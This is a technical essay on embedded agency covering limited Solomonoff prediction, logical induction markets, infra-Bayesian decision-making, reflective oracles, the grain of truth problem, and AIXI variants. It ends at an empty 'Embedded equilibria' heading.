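An agent that lacks the computing power to evaluate every program it might run also cannot examine every possible world. Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, avoids this problem because it is larger than any environment it considers and can run every program. A predictor inside its world has less computing power, and Soares describes what happens if it simply considers fewer programs.

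Suppose a limited Solomonoff predictor considers only programs that are shorter than $l$ bits and run for at most $t$ steps per turn. It has to run all of them to make a prediction, which takes more than $t$ steps. Any world that contains the predictor must therefore also run for more than $t$ steps per turn. The predictor excludes all such worlds, so it gives zero probability to its own existence. With $l = 20$ and $t = 1000$, for example, there are about a million programs, and running them takes up to a billion steps. Raising $t$ doesn't help, because the predictor's running time rises with it.

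This need not make its predictions bad. A hypothesis only has to produce the right observations, and a short, fast program can do that if the predictor is watching a blinking light. The trouble starts when the observations depend on a computation too long for any of its hypotheses, as they would if the predictor could see its own output on a screen. (Other agents can cause the same trouble.)

### What a Bayesian loses

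Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his method's predictions converge to the true probabilities if a computable distribution generates the observations. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on AI alignment, explained on the podcast AXRP that such guarantees are lost when the truth is not among the hypotheses. Some return if the world settles into a stable statistical pattern, which in physics corresponds to the heat death of the universe, but Kosoy does not consider that realistic.

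Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 25 percent of the time and that it lands heads 75 percent of the time. The agent starts out considering them equally likely. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75 percent, and each tail triples the odds in favour of 25 percent. A lead of ten heads, which is common after 100 flips, makes the odds 59,049 to 1. If the flips go on forever, the lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so the agent keeps swinging from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other and never settles on 50 percent.

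The agent still has a guarantee about its log loss, which is the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over all flips, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what happened. It gives every sequence of flips at least half the probability that either hypothesis gives it, so its total loss is at most one bit more than that of the better hypothesis, whatever generates the flips. But because the coin is fair, each hypothesis loses about 1.21 bits per flip on average, while a predictor that always gave heads a probability of 1/2 would lose 1. Soares's limited predictor is similarly guaranteed to do almost as well as the best small, fast program on its list, but that program may still be a poor model of the predictor's world.

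### Prices for unproved statements

An agent can often describe a computation that it cannot carry out. It may know a program's code and input but not its output. This is called logical uncertainty. Soares concluded in 2015 that embedded agents would need a theory of it and that no satisfactory one existed.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $\varphi$ is true, then $1+1=2$ implies it, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. The laws of probability require that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of $\varphi$ as of $1+1=2$, without doing any calculation. I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950.

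*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-developed answer, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. Every day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. The aim is for sentences to be well priced long before the prover reaches them.

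Traders try to beat the market. Each day, a trader produces a strategy that specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. Its time for doing so on day $n$ can grow only as a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. To define what it means to beat the market, let $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$ at the market's prices, and let $D_n$ be the list of sentences proved by day $n$. A world $\mathbb{W}$ labels every sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day $n$ if it agrees with $D_n$ and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the set of its possible net worths,

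$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}$$

is bounded below but not above. In other words, the trader risks only a limited sum and can gain without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the market prices $1+1=2$ at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never risked more than \$4.50. From then on it gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If the prover establishes "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" while $\varphi$ costs 20 cents and $\psi$ costs 30, then ten shares of each cost \$5 in total and are together worth at least \$10 in every plausible world.

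### How a fixed point sets the prices

The prices must account for trades that depend on the prices, and for some sentences this circularity is severe. Let $\chi$ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader buys $\chi$ at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any other price, no price is stable. Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore require strategies to be continuous, so that a trader shifts gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, and at some price in between does neither.

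Now consider all the prices $\mathbb{V}$ that the market might set today, and adjust each by the amount the trader would buy at those prices:

$$\text{fix}(\mathbb{V})(\varphi) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \mathbb{V}(\varphi) + T(\mathbb{V})[\varphi])\big)$$

Here $T(\mathbb{V})[\varphi]$ is the number of shares of $\varphi$ the trader buys, which is negative if it sells. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that a continuous map like this one leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is already \$1, since otherwise the purchase would push the price up, and similarly sells one only if its price is already \$0. It therefore cannot profit in any world.

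With several traders, the market applies this procedure to their combined orders. Suppose one trader buys $3(0.8 - p)$ shares of a sentence at price $p$, and a poorer one buys $0.2 - p$. Their orders cancel at $p = 0.65$, where the first buys 0.45 shares and the second sells 0.45. The price is an average of their opinions, weighted by how much each is prepared to trade.

The full algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders, gives each a budget that limits its losses, and pools them, with smaller weights for those further down the list. On day $n$ it searches by brute force for prices at which the pool can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world, so the pool's total gain stays below \$1. Because the budgets limit the pool's losses, any trader that gained without bound would make the pool's gain unbounded too. Therefore no trader can gain without bound, and the market is a logical inductor.

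### What logical inductors learn

Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that their algorithm is computable and works with any theorem prover. They derive many properties from the criterion alone, mostly by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

One property concerns the digits of π. A trader has enough time on day $n$ to compute the $n$th digit, so the example uses digits much further out, at positions given by the Ackermann function. In the function's usual version, the third position is 61 and the fourth is too long to write down. Suppose no feasible method can pick out digits in this sequence that are more likely than others to be 7. Then the price of "the $n$th digit in the sequence is a 7" on day $n$ converges to 10 cents. If it stayed near 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares, collecting 15 cents for each and paying out 10 on average. The price for any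 particular digit would eventually move to 0 or \$1, once the prover had settled that digit.

Logical inductors also learn patterns among theorems. If a fast program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches \$1 as $n$ grows, even if the theorem won't be proved until much later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, Hardy could believe the next one before anyone proved it.

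A logical inductor avoids the problem with Soares's predictor because it can price sentences about its own prices. It can do this because writing down a sentence about a computation doesn't require running it. For paradoxical sentences such as $\chi$, the price converges to the threshold, here 50 cents. The 2017 paper illustrates this with a friend who has a brain scanner and asks how confident you are that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim" tomorrow at 10am. The claim is true only if your confidence at that time is below 80 percent, so a sensible person's confidence stays so close to 80 percent that the scanner could find it on either side.

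The result on self-trust is, roughly,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

If a logical inductor supposes that it will later give $\varphi$ a probability above 95 percent, then on that supposition it now gives $\varphi$ at least about 95 percent, even if it currently thinks $\varphi$ unlikely. Löb's theorem rules out the analogous trust for an agent that accepts only proofs. The exact theorem lets today's probabilities depend on later ones only with limited precision, because paradoxes would otherwise break it. For example, if $\varphi$ is "my later probability for $\varphi$ will be below 50 percent" and that probability will be exactly 50 percent, then $\varphi$ is false, and trusting the later probability would be a mistake.

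### Speed and action

Nearly all these results hold only in the limit, and Garrabrant and his co-authors call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that nobody can compute how long convergence takes. Suppose a program could give, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of \$1 if the sentence were provable. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was outside any margin after the day given for it. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below \$1, so the check would eventually rule that sentence out. But no program can decide provability in general, so no program can calculate these days. The theorem on self-trust therefore gives no assurance about any particular day.

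Logical induction also has no rule for choosing actions, and an agent can't direct the algorithm's effort towards an urgent question. The algorithm guarantees nothing about probabilities conditional on false suppositions. A deterministic agent makes such a supposition about its own program when it considers an action it won't take. As the probability of "my program outputs this action" falls to zero, the probabilities conditional on it may become unreasonable.

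The algorithm isn't small either. Its guarantees cover patterns that polynomial-time traders can find, but it needs far more time than those traders do. It shows that a computable reasoner can have sensible beliefs about computations it hasn't run, which standard probability theory could not express.

Most of the ideas used here are old. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti justified the laws of probability by showing that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Garrabrant and his co-authors weaken this standard to cover only bets that a fast program can find. In Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic probability, an event has probability zero if a gambler who risks a limited sum can become infinitely rich when it happens. In 2005, Shafer, Vovk and Akimichi Takemura used continuity to choose forecasts that a given betting strategy cannot beat. The new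 step was to apply such ideas to all of logic at once, against every polynomial-time trader.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

A trader in a logical inductor doesn't need a complete model of the world. For example, it can profit from a difference in price between $\varphi$ and "not not $\varphi$" without any information about what $\varphi$ means. Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism similarly lets an agent that acts use hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

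In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is zero. It knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits, which may follow a rule too complex for it to compute. A single probability distribution still has to assign probabilities to the odd bits. Kosoy describes ordinary Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Infra-Bayesianism instead represents the hypothesis as the set of all distributions in which the even bits are certain to be zero. The odd bits then can't make the hypothesis false. Averaging the distributions in the set would bring the problem back, because the average is a single distribution that makes definite predictions about the odd bits.

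An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over such sets and judges each policy by the worst case within each set. If hypothesis $H_i$ has prior weight $w_i$ and $U$ is utility, it picks

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i w_i \min_{\mu \in H_i} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U]$$

The infra-Bayesian agent could hold a single hypothesis about the fair coin, that the chance of heads is somewhere between 25 and 75 percent, which is true but incomplete. Suppose it can have either \$6 or a bet that pays \$10 on heads. If the chance of heads is 25 percent, the worst case its hypothesis allows, the bet pays \$2.50 on average, so the agent takes the \$6. The Bayesian agent, when it is nearly certain that the chance is 75 percent, values the bet at about \$7.50 and chooses it, though it is really worth \$5. If the sure amount were \$4 instead of \$6, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution would still lead it to turn down the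 bet, which is worth \$1 more.

Economists have used this decision rule since 1989, when Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preference and called it maxmin expected utility. Sets of distributions come from an older field, imprecise probability. Kosoy says the main novelty was connecting these ideas to reinforcement learning, which also required generalizing them, because the obvious way to update a set of distributions makes an agent abandon its own plans.

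An urn of the kind Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 illustrates the difficulty. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins \$9. If not, the agent learns this and bets on red or black, again for \$9. Planning to bet on black is worth \$6 whatever the proportions, because two thirds of the balls are black or yellow. Planning to bet on red could be worth as little as \$3, so the agent plans to bet on black. But if it then learns that the ball isn't yellow and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set, the chance of red is at least one third, while the chance of black might be zero. It therefore bets on red instead.

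Kosoy and Appel's agent keeps two further numbers for each distribution: the probability that distribution gave to what has happened, and the expected utility it assigned to what might have happened instead. If there are $y$ yellow balls, the agent then values its options, in dollars, at

$$\text{black: } \frac{60-y}{10} + \frac{y}{10} = 6 \qquad\qquad \text{red: } 3 + \frac{y}{10}$$

where $y/10$ is the value of the prize for a yellow ball. The worst case for red is still \$3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

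Kosoy says that if the real world lies in one of the agent's sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. This is a weaker form of realizability. Some hypothesis must still be true, but a small agent can meet this condition much more easily when its hypotheses may be incomplete. For example, the set of all distributions always contains the real world, though it is no use for planning. At the time of the interview, Kosoy and Appel had derived specific rates of learning only for toy settings.

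### A physicalist version

Basic infra-Bayesianism still assumes fixed channels for actions and observations, since its hypotheses are about how observations depend on actions. Kosoy and Appel later developed a physicalist version without this assumption. Here, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and about what every program outputs. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running, and the agent locates itself by finding where the universe runs the agent's source code.

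An agent like AIXI needs each hypothesis to include a rule for translating physics into its observations, such as the pixels of its camera. Kosoy and Appel argue that this distorts which hypotheses the agent treats as simple. The hypothesis that physics changes once all the pixels go black takes few extra bits to describe, so the agent would take it seriously, even though covering the camera shouldn't change physics.

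The physicalist version depends on sets of distributions. A hypothesis has to leave a program's output open if it is to be used to ask whether the universe runs that program. With a single distribution, the transform implies that almost every program is always running.

The theory also restricts what an agent can want. It requires that running more computations never makes an outcome worse. The destruction of the universe is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an agent that cares only about its own experiences must consider death worse than any suffering. Kosoy acknowledges that people can easily imagine fates worse than death, and regards this as the strongest objection to the theory.

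### Competing with the best small model

Kosoy says that virtually all theoretical research on reinforcement learning has assumed realizability. The neighbouring field of online learning has managed without it for decades. In its basic problem, an agent follows the advice of one of $N$ experts in each of $T$ rounds and then sees how everyone's advice turned out, with losses between 0 and 1. A simple method that shifts weight towards successful experts has an expected total loss at most

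$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

greater than that of the best expert. This difference is called regret. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds it is at most 186, or less than 0.02 per round. The bound holds for any sequence of events, including one that no expert can predict and no computer could generate. An agent can use small programs as its experts and need not include a true model of the world. There are similar bounds for bandit problems, in which the agent learns only the result of its own choice.

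Statisticians have also studied what Bayesian learning does when every hypothesis is false. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, with independent repeated observations, beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth, measured by expected log loss. In the coin example both hypotheses are equally close, so the agent never settles on one. The closest hypothesis can still lead to bad actions. For example, a model that predicts most of a camera's pixels well may miss a small obstacle that the agent needs to avoid.

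Standard theory can therefore still handle prediction when the agent is too small to model its world. Action is harder, because regret compares the agent with each expert on the events that actually occurred. If a robot breaks its arm in the first round, every expert does badly from then on, and the robot's regret may be close to zero. The bound doesn't count the reward an expert would have earned by keeping the arm intact. Theorists usually get stronger guarantees by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Infra-Bayesianism evaluates whole policies, so it counts such consequences, but an agent can still break its arm while learning which hypothesis is true.

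### The big world hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, the idea that the world is bigger than the agent is known as the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024. If an agent lacks the capacity to learn the best fixed policy, it should keep adapting to whatever part of the world it is in. Researchers have usually modelled such agents by limiting their memory, computing power or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues object that these limits can be arbitrary and make it harder to study what happens as agents grow.

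In their model, embedding limits the agent because the agent is a finite machine, or automaton, that its environment simulates. The environment is always larger than the automaton, and there are some sequences of inputs and outputs that the automaton cannot produce.

They propose a goal for such an agent, called interactivity. Let $b_t$ be the agent's input and output at time $t$, and let $\mathbb{K}(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. Interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

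$$\mathbb{I}_T = \mathbb{K}(b_{t:t+T-1}) - \mathbb{K}(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's future behaviour when given its past behaviour. An agent that repeats one action forever scores almost nothing, because its future is simple anyway. Random behaviour also scores almost nothing, because the past doesn't help to predict it. If the past is a string of 1,000 random bits and the future repeats it, the score is close to 1,000. Lewandowski and his co-authors suggest that interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour, a thesis they describe as speculative. They prove that an agent's capacity bounds the highest interactivity it can reach, both from above and from below.

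No algorithm can compute $\mathbb{K}$ in general, so they replace it with prediction error. The agent predicts its own future inputs and outputs, and its score is how much a predictor that keeps learning outperforms a copy frozen at the start. Their second theorem states that an agent maximizing this score is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

They tested this on agents that observe only their own actions. A policy using a deep network with the ReLU nonlinearity could not sustain its score, and its actions showed no predictable structure. A deep linear network sustained its score, and its actions followed a slowly changing wave. The wave was easy to predict from one moment to the next, but no fixed linear predictor could follow all of it. Making the linear network deeper raised the score greatly, while making it wider helped only slightly.

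The second half of the theorem depends heavily on the choice of goal, because a predictor that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy and so scores zero by definition. This doesn't prove that an agent seeking ordinary reward in a big world must keep learning. The experiments had no world outside the agent, so they didn't test an agent smaller than its world. Lewandowski and his co-authors speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximizes reward.

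## Agents that predict one another

An agent with more computing power can model a larger world, but it may still be unable to model another agent like itself. AIXI's hypotheses, for example, are the environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. AIXI itself is harder to compute than these environments, and so is a version whose actions are only nearly optimal. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, and the first one's predictions there need not converge to the truth.

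The difficulty isn't limited to AIXI. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates it with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has read the other's source code. They can't both predict each other perfectly, because the first would then choose to match and the second to differ, and no pair of choices does both. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, both run forever. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, doesn't help, because it doesn't work on programs that consult it.

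Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomize. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads with probability one half. But game theory starts from a list of the players and treats them as different in kind from everything else. An embedded agent has no such list, and the other player is just another part of its environment, like a rock.

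### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists faced a version of this problem in repeated games. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer studied players who know the game but not each other's strategies. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to their current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use, play comes close to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies.

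The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the other players' real strategies are best responses to their own beliefs. To be sure of meeting it, the players need a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of this kind.

One small solution is a set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other earns 0. The set has one strategy for each possible deadline, and one with no deadline. Each strategy cooperates until its deadline or until someone defects, and then defects forever. Against an opponent who will defect from round 10, a patient player should defect from round 9, which is another strategy in the set. Whatever mixture of beliefs a patient player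 has about the opponent's deadline, the set contains a best response.

Adding one more natural strategy, tit-for-tat, breaks this property, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a patient player is nearly certain that its opponent either has a deadline at round 10 (probability 0.6) or plays tit-for-tat (probability 0.4). Its best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. If the opponent cooperated in round 10, it must be playing tit-for-tat, and the player should go back to cooperating. No strategy in the enlarged set follows this plan, because those with deadlines never return to cooperation and tit-for-tat never defects first. Adding the plan to the set would change the players' beliefs, which would change their best responses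 again.

The set of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large for any prior to give each member a positive probability. Work by Nachbar and by Foster and Young between 1997 and 2005 proved that several desirable properties cannot all hold in any set that solves the problem. Before 2016, the only known solutions were small examples like the one with deadlines.

### How a reflective oracle works

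In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. Fallenstein and her co-authors defined one that takes questions of the form "is the probability that program $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?" The program $M$ can flip coins, and it can consult the same oracle. If $M$ is certain to stop and output either 0 or 1, a reflective oracle obeys three rules:

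- If the probability is greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than $p$, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random, with any fixed chance of a yes.

The third rule prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could query whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

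1. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0. The probability of a 1 is then zero, so the oracle should have answered no.
2. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the oracle should have answered yes.
3. The oracle must therefore answer at random, which it may do only if the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. Since the program outputs 1 whenever the answer is no, the oracle has to answer yes half the time and no half the time.

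The random answers need not be evenly split. If the program queries the oracle about a probability of 0.8 instead, it must output 1 exactly 80 percent of the time, so the oracle answers yes 20 percent of the time.

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose it has two actions with expected utilities $u_0$ and $u_1$, both between 0 and 1. It writes a program that simulates the world after each action and outputs 1 with probability

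$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The simulated world may contain other agents that reason about this one, but no agent gets stuck in a loop, because the agent asks the oracle about the program instead of running it.

In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, let winning be worth 1, and let $h$ be the probability that the second player chooses heads. Heads is then worth $h$ to the first player and tails $1-h$, so the formula gives $h$. The first player in effect asks the oracle whether the second is more likely to choose heads than tails, and chooses heads if the answer is yes. The second player asks whether the first is more likely to choose tails, and chooses heads if so. A definite answer to either question leads to a contradiction, so the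 oracle answers both at random and each player chooses heads half the time.

Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in any one-shot game, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The oracle supplies the players' randomness, and each player is one part of the program that describes the world.

### Why such oracles exist

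The oracle has to answer infinitely many questions, and the right answer to one may depend on its answers to others. Any assignment that gives each question a probability of a yes determines how every program behaves. That behaviour determines whether the rules permit a yes, a no, or any mixture of the two for each question. A reflective oracle is a consistent assignment, meaning one that the rules permit given the behaviour it produces.

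For the contrary program with its threshold of one half, let $q$ be the assigned probability of a yes. If $q$ is below one half, the program outputs 1 most of the time, so the rules require a yes. If $q$ is above one half, they require a no. If $q$ is exactly one half, they allow any probability, so one half is the only value that satisfies them. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed point theorem, published in 1952, guarantees that probabilities can be assigned to all questions at once in a way that satisfies the rules.

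John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that games have equilibria. For certain finite sets of questions, Fallenstein and her co-authors construct a game whose equilibria supply the oracle's answers. The prices in a logical inductor also come from a fixed point theorem.

The ingredients of reflective oracles are therefore old. But neither game theory nor the theory of AIXI had a device that a program could consult about other programs that consult the same device. Researchers had to invent one before they could mathematically describe a world containing several ideal agents that each model all of it. This is stronger evidence for the need for new mathematics than reward tampering or heat, where adding a variable to an old model was enough.

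### Learning to play an equilibrium

Leike and his co-authors replaced AIXI's hypotheses with every environment that a program with a reflective oracle can generate. They proved that a Bayesian mixture of these environments is itself one of them, and that an agent with the same oracle can carry out the best policy for any of them. A world that contains several such agents is therefore one of each agent's hypotheses. This solves the grain of truth problem for a set that includes every computable strategy. Researchers call the resulting agent reflective AIXI.

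They also proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that a program can make guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. At stage $k$, the program assigns answers to the first $k$ questions, rounding each probability to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs those questions are about for $k$ steps and checks whether the answers break any rule. If it can't extend the answers consistently to the next stage, it goes back and tries different ones. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program eventually stops revising its choice at that stage.

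The version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle can model its equals, and it is easier to approximate than the original AIXI, which can't model its equals and is not limit computable. A reflective oracle is also weaker than a halting oracle, because its random answers hide the information needed to determine which programs halt.

In a repeated game that all the players know, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem should then lead Bayesian agents to an approximate equilibrium. Leike and his co-authors wrote in 2016 that this followed immediately. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper that Leike and Taylor co-wrote, concedes that the earlier work had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and supplies one. It calls it particularly surprising that equilibria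 with random choices arise, since nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomize.

Bayesian agents can fail if they don't know the game, even when the truth is among their hypotheses. In an example from the 2016 paper, two agents play matching pennies without knowing what they are playing. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its behaviour, the first by always choosing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each starts with a strong belief that departing from its habit would bring zero reward forever. Neither ever departs, so neither finds out that the belief is false.

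The remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The agent therefore tries out even hypotheses it considers unlikely. Leike and his co-authors proved that if all the agents do this, then in any computable environment the probability that a given agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1. The agents learn only about situations that arise, so their plans for other situations can remain bad.

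An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike notes that two agents using Thompson sampling may not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is an equilibrium too. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

These results also assume that all the agents consult the same oracle, which can help them coordinate. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each can keep left or right. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Each equilibrium has its own reflective oracle, so drivers who consult the same one can choose the same side without having met. If one used an oracle for keeping left and the other an oracle for keeping right, they would crash. The theory does not explain how separate agents would come to share an oracle.

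### A simpler change to AIXI

Reflective oracles are a large addition to AIXI, and a smaller one might have been enough. AIXI predicts its percepts (observations and rewards) and takes its own actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant, joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's method to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. It evaluates an action by predicting which percepts usually follow it, given the history so far. Others had generally assumed that this approach would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

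Because joint AIXI's actions come from outside its hypotheses, Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Their test environment copies each action back to the agent as its next percept, a pattern a person would soon notice. They adapted an earlier theorem about Solomonoff's method to show that, for some uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percept does not converge to 1. The original AIXI does learn this environment, because copying is one of its hypotheses and it does not model where the actions come from.

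Some of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. For example, the mixture might give 0.70 to the correct percept, 0.01 to the wrong one, and the remaining 0.29 to the sequence ending. Normalization rescales the first two probabilities to add up to 1, which raises that of the correct percept to about 0.986. Wyeth and Hutter proved that a normalized predictor eventually becomes nearly certain of the correct percept in any deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever actions the adversary picks. So in the copying environment, even the unnormalized predictor learns to rule out the wrong percept, but it may never rule out that the sequence is about to end. Whether normalization also works in environments with chance events is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

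The adversary is also a strong assumption, because a real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a sequence that misleads it. Wyeth and Hutter remark that joint AIXI's "presumed failure" was the motivation for studying reflective AIXI. Part of the case for new mathematics therefore rested on a failure that nobody had proved, and rescaling the probabilities repairs at least some of that failure.

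But this repair does not extend to worlds with several such agents. The positive result covers only computable environments, and a world that contains a second joint AIXI is generally not computable.

Catt and colleagues proposed another variant, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has separate beliefs about its environment and its own policy. It looks only one step ahead, picking the action that would be best if it afterwards behaved as it expects to. It learns to predict its own choices by observing them, so its estimates gradually include its future improvements. Under certain assumptions its behaviour approaches AIXI's. One assumption is that the policy it follows is among those it considers. Catt and colleagues did not show how to satisfy this assumption, but Wyeth and colleagues satisfied it in 2025 with a reflective oracle.

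### Beliefs about universes that contain the believer

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions, and about its environment only from its percepts. Meulemans and his co-authors combine the two in embedded agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. An agent's own action is then evidence about which universe it is in, and therefore about the other agents there. For example, if several AI systems are copies of one base model, each can learn something about the others from its own actions.

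A prior that favours short programs makes such links likely, because a program that runs the same agent twice is shorter than one that specifies two unrelated agents. Meulemans and his co-authors prove that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

This matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. Standard game theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy of oneself, because defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does. Meulemans and his co-authors consider two identical embedded agents that play repeatedly but don't know that they are identical. Each agent cares only about the current round, so later punishment can't deter it from defecting. At the start, each agent gives probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy of itself, and $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy having been drawn independently from a common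 pool.

Let $c$ be the agent's current probability that the other is a copy, and let $s$ be the chance that an independent policy would cooperate in this round. With the payoffs above, the two actions are worth

$$\text{cooperate: } 2\big[c + (1-c)s\big] \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-c)s$$

Cooperating is better exactly when $c$ is above one half. This comparison treats the agent's action as evidence of what the other agent will do, as in evidential decision theory.

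Each round in which both agents do the same thing raises $c$. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy from the pool defects in the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who also defects. If both agents have defected for $k$ rounds, the copy hypothesis gave that history a probability of $m_k$. The independent hypothesis gave it only $m_k^2$, since it needed two separate policies to defect every time. Bayes' rule gives

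$$c = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

Suppose that $\alpha = 0.1$ and $m_k = 0.05 + 0.95/2^k$, so that 5 percent of the pool always defects.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | $m_k$ | Probability of a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 | defect |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.175 | defect |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.279 | defect |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.397 | defect |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | cooperate |

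Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on, and every further match makes them more confident. But if $\alpha$ were below about 0.048, they would defect forever, because the agents who always defect would keep $c$ below one half.

The outcome thus depends on the prior. Meulemans and his co-authors argue for a large $\alpha$, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity. The argument is most convincing where copies are common, as they are among AI systems. In the example, the agent would also lose little by mistaking a stranger for a copy. If the stranger always defected, the agent would earn 0 instead of 1 in the fifth round, conclude that the stranger was not a copy, and defect from then on.

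### Embedded equilibria

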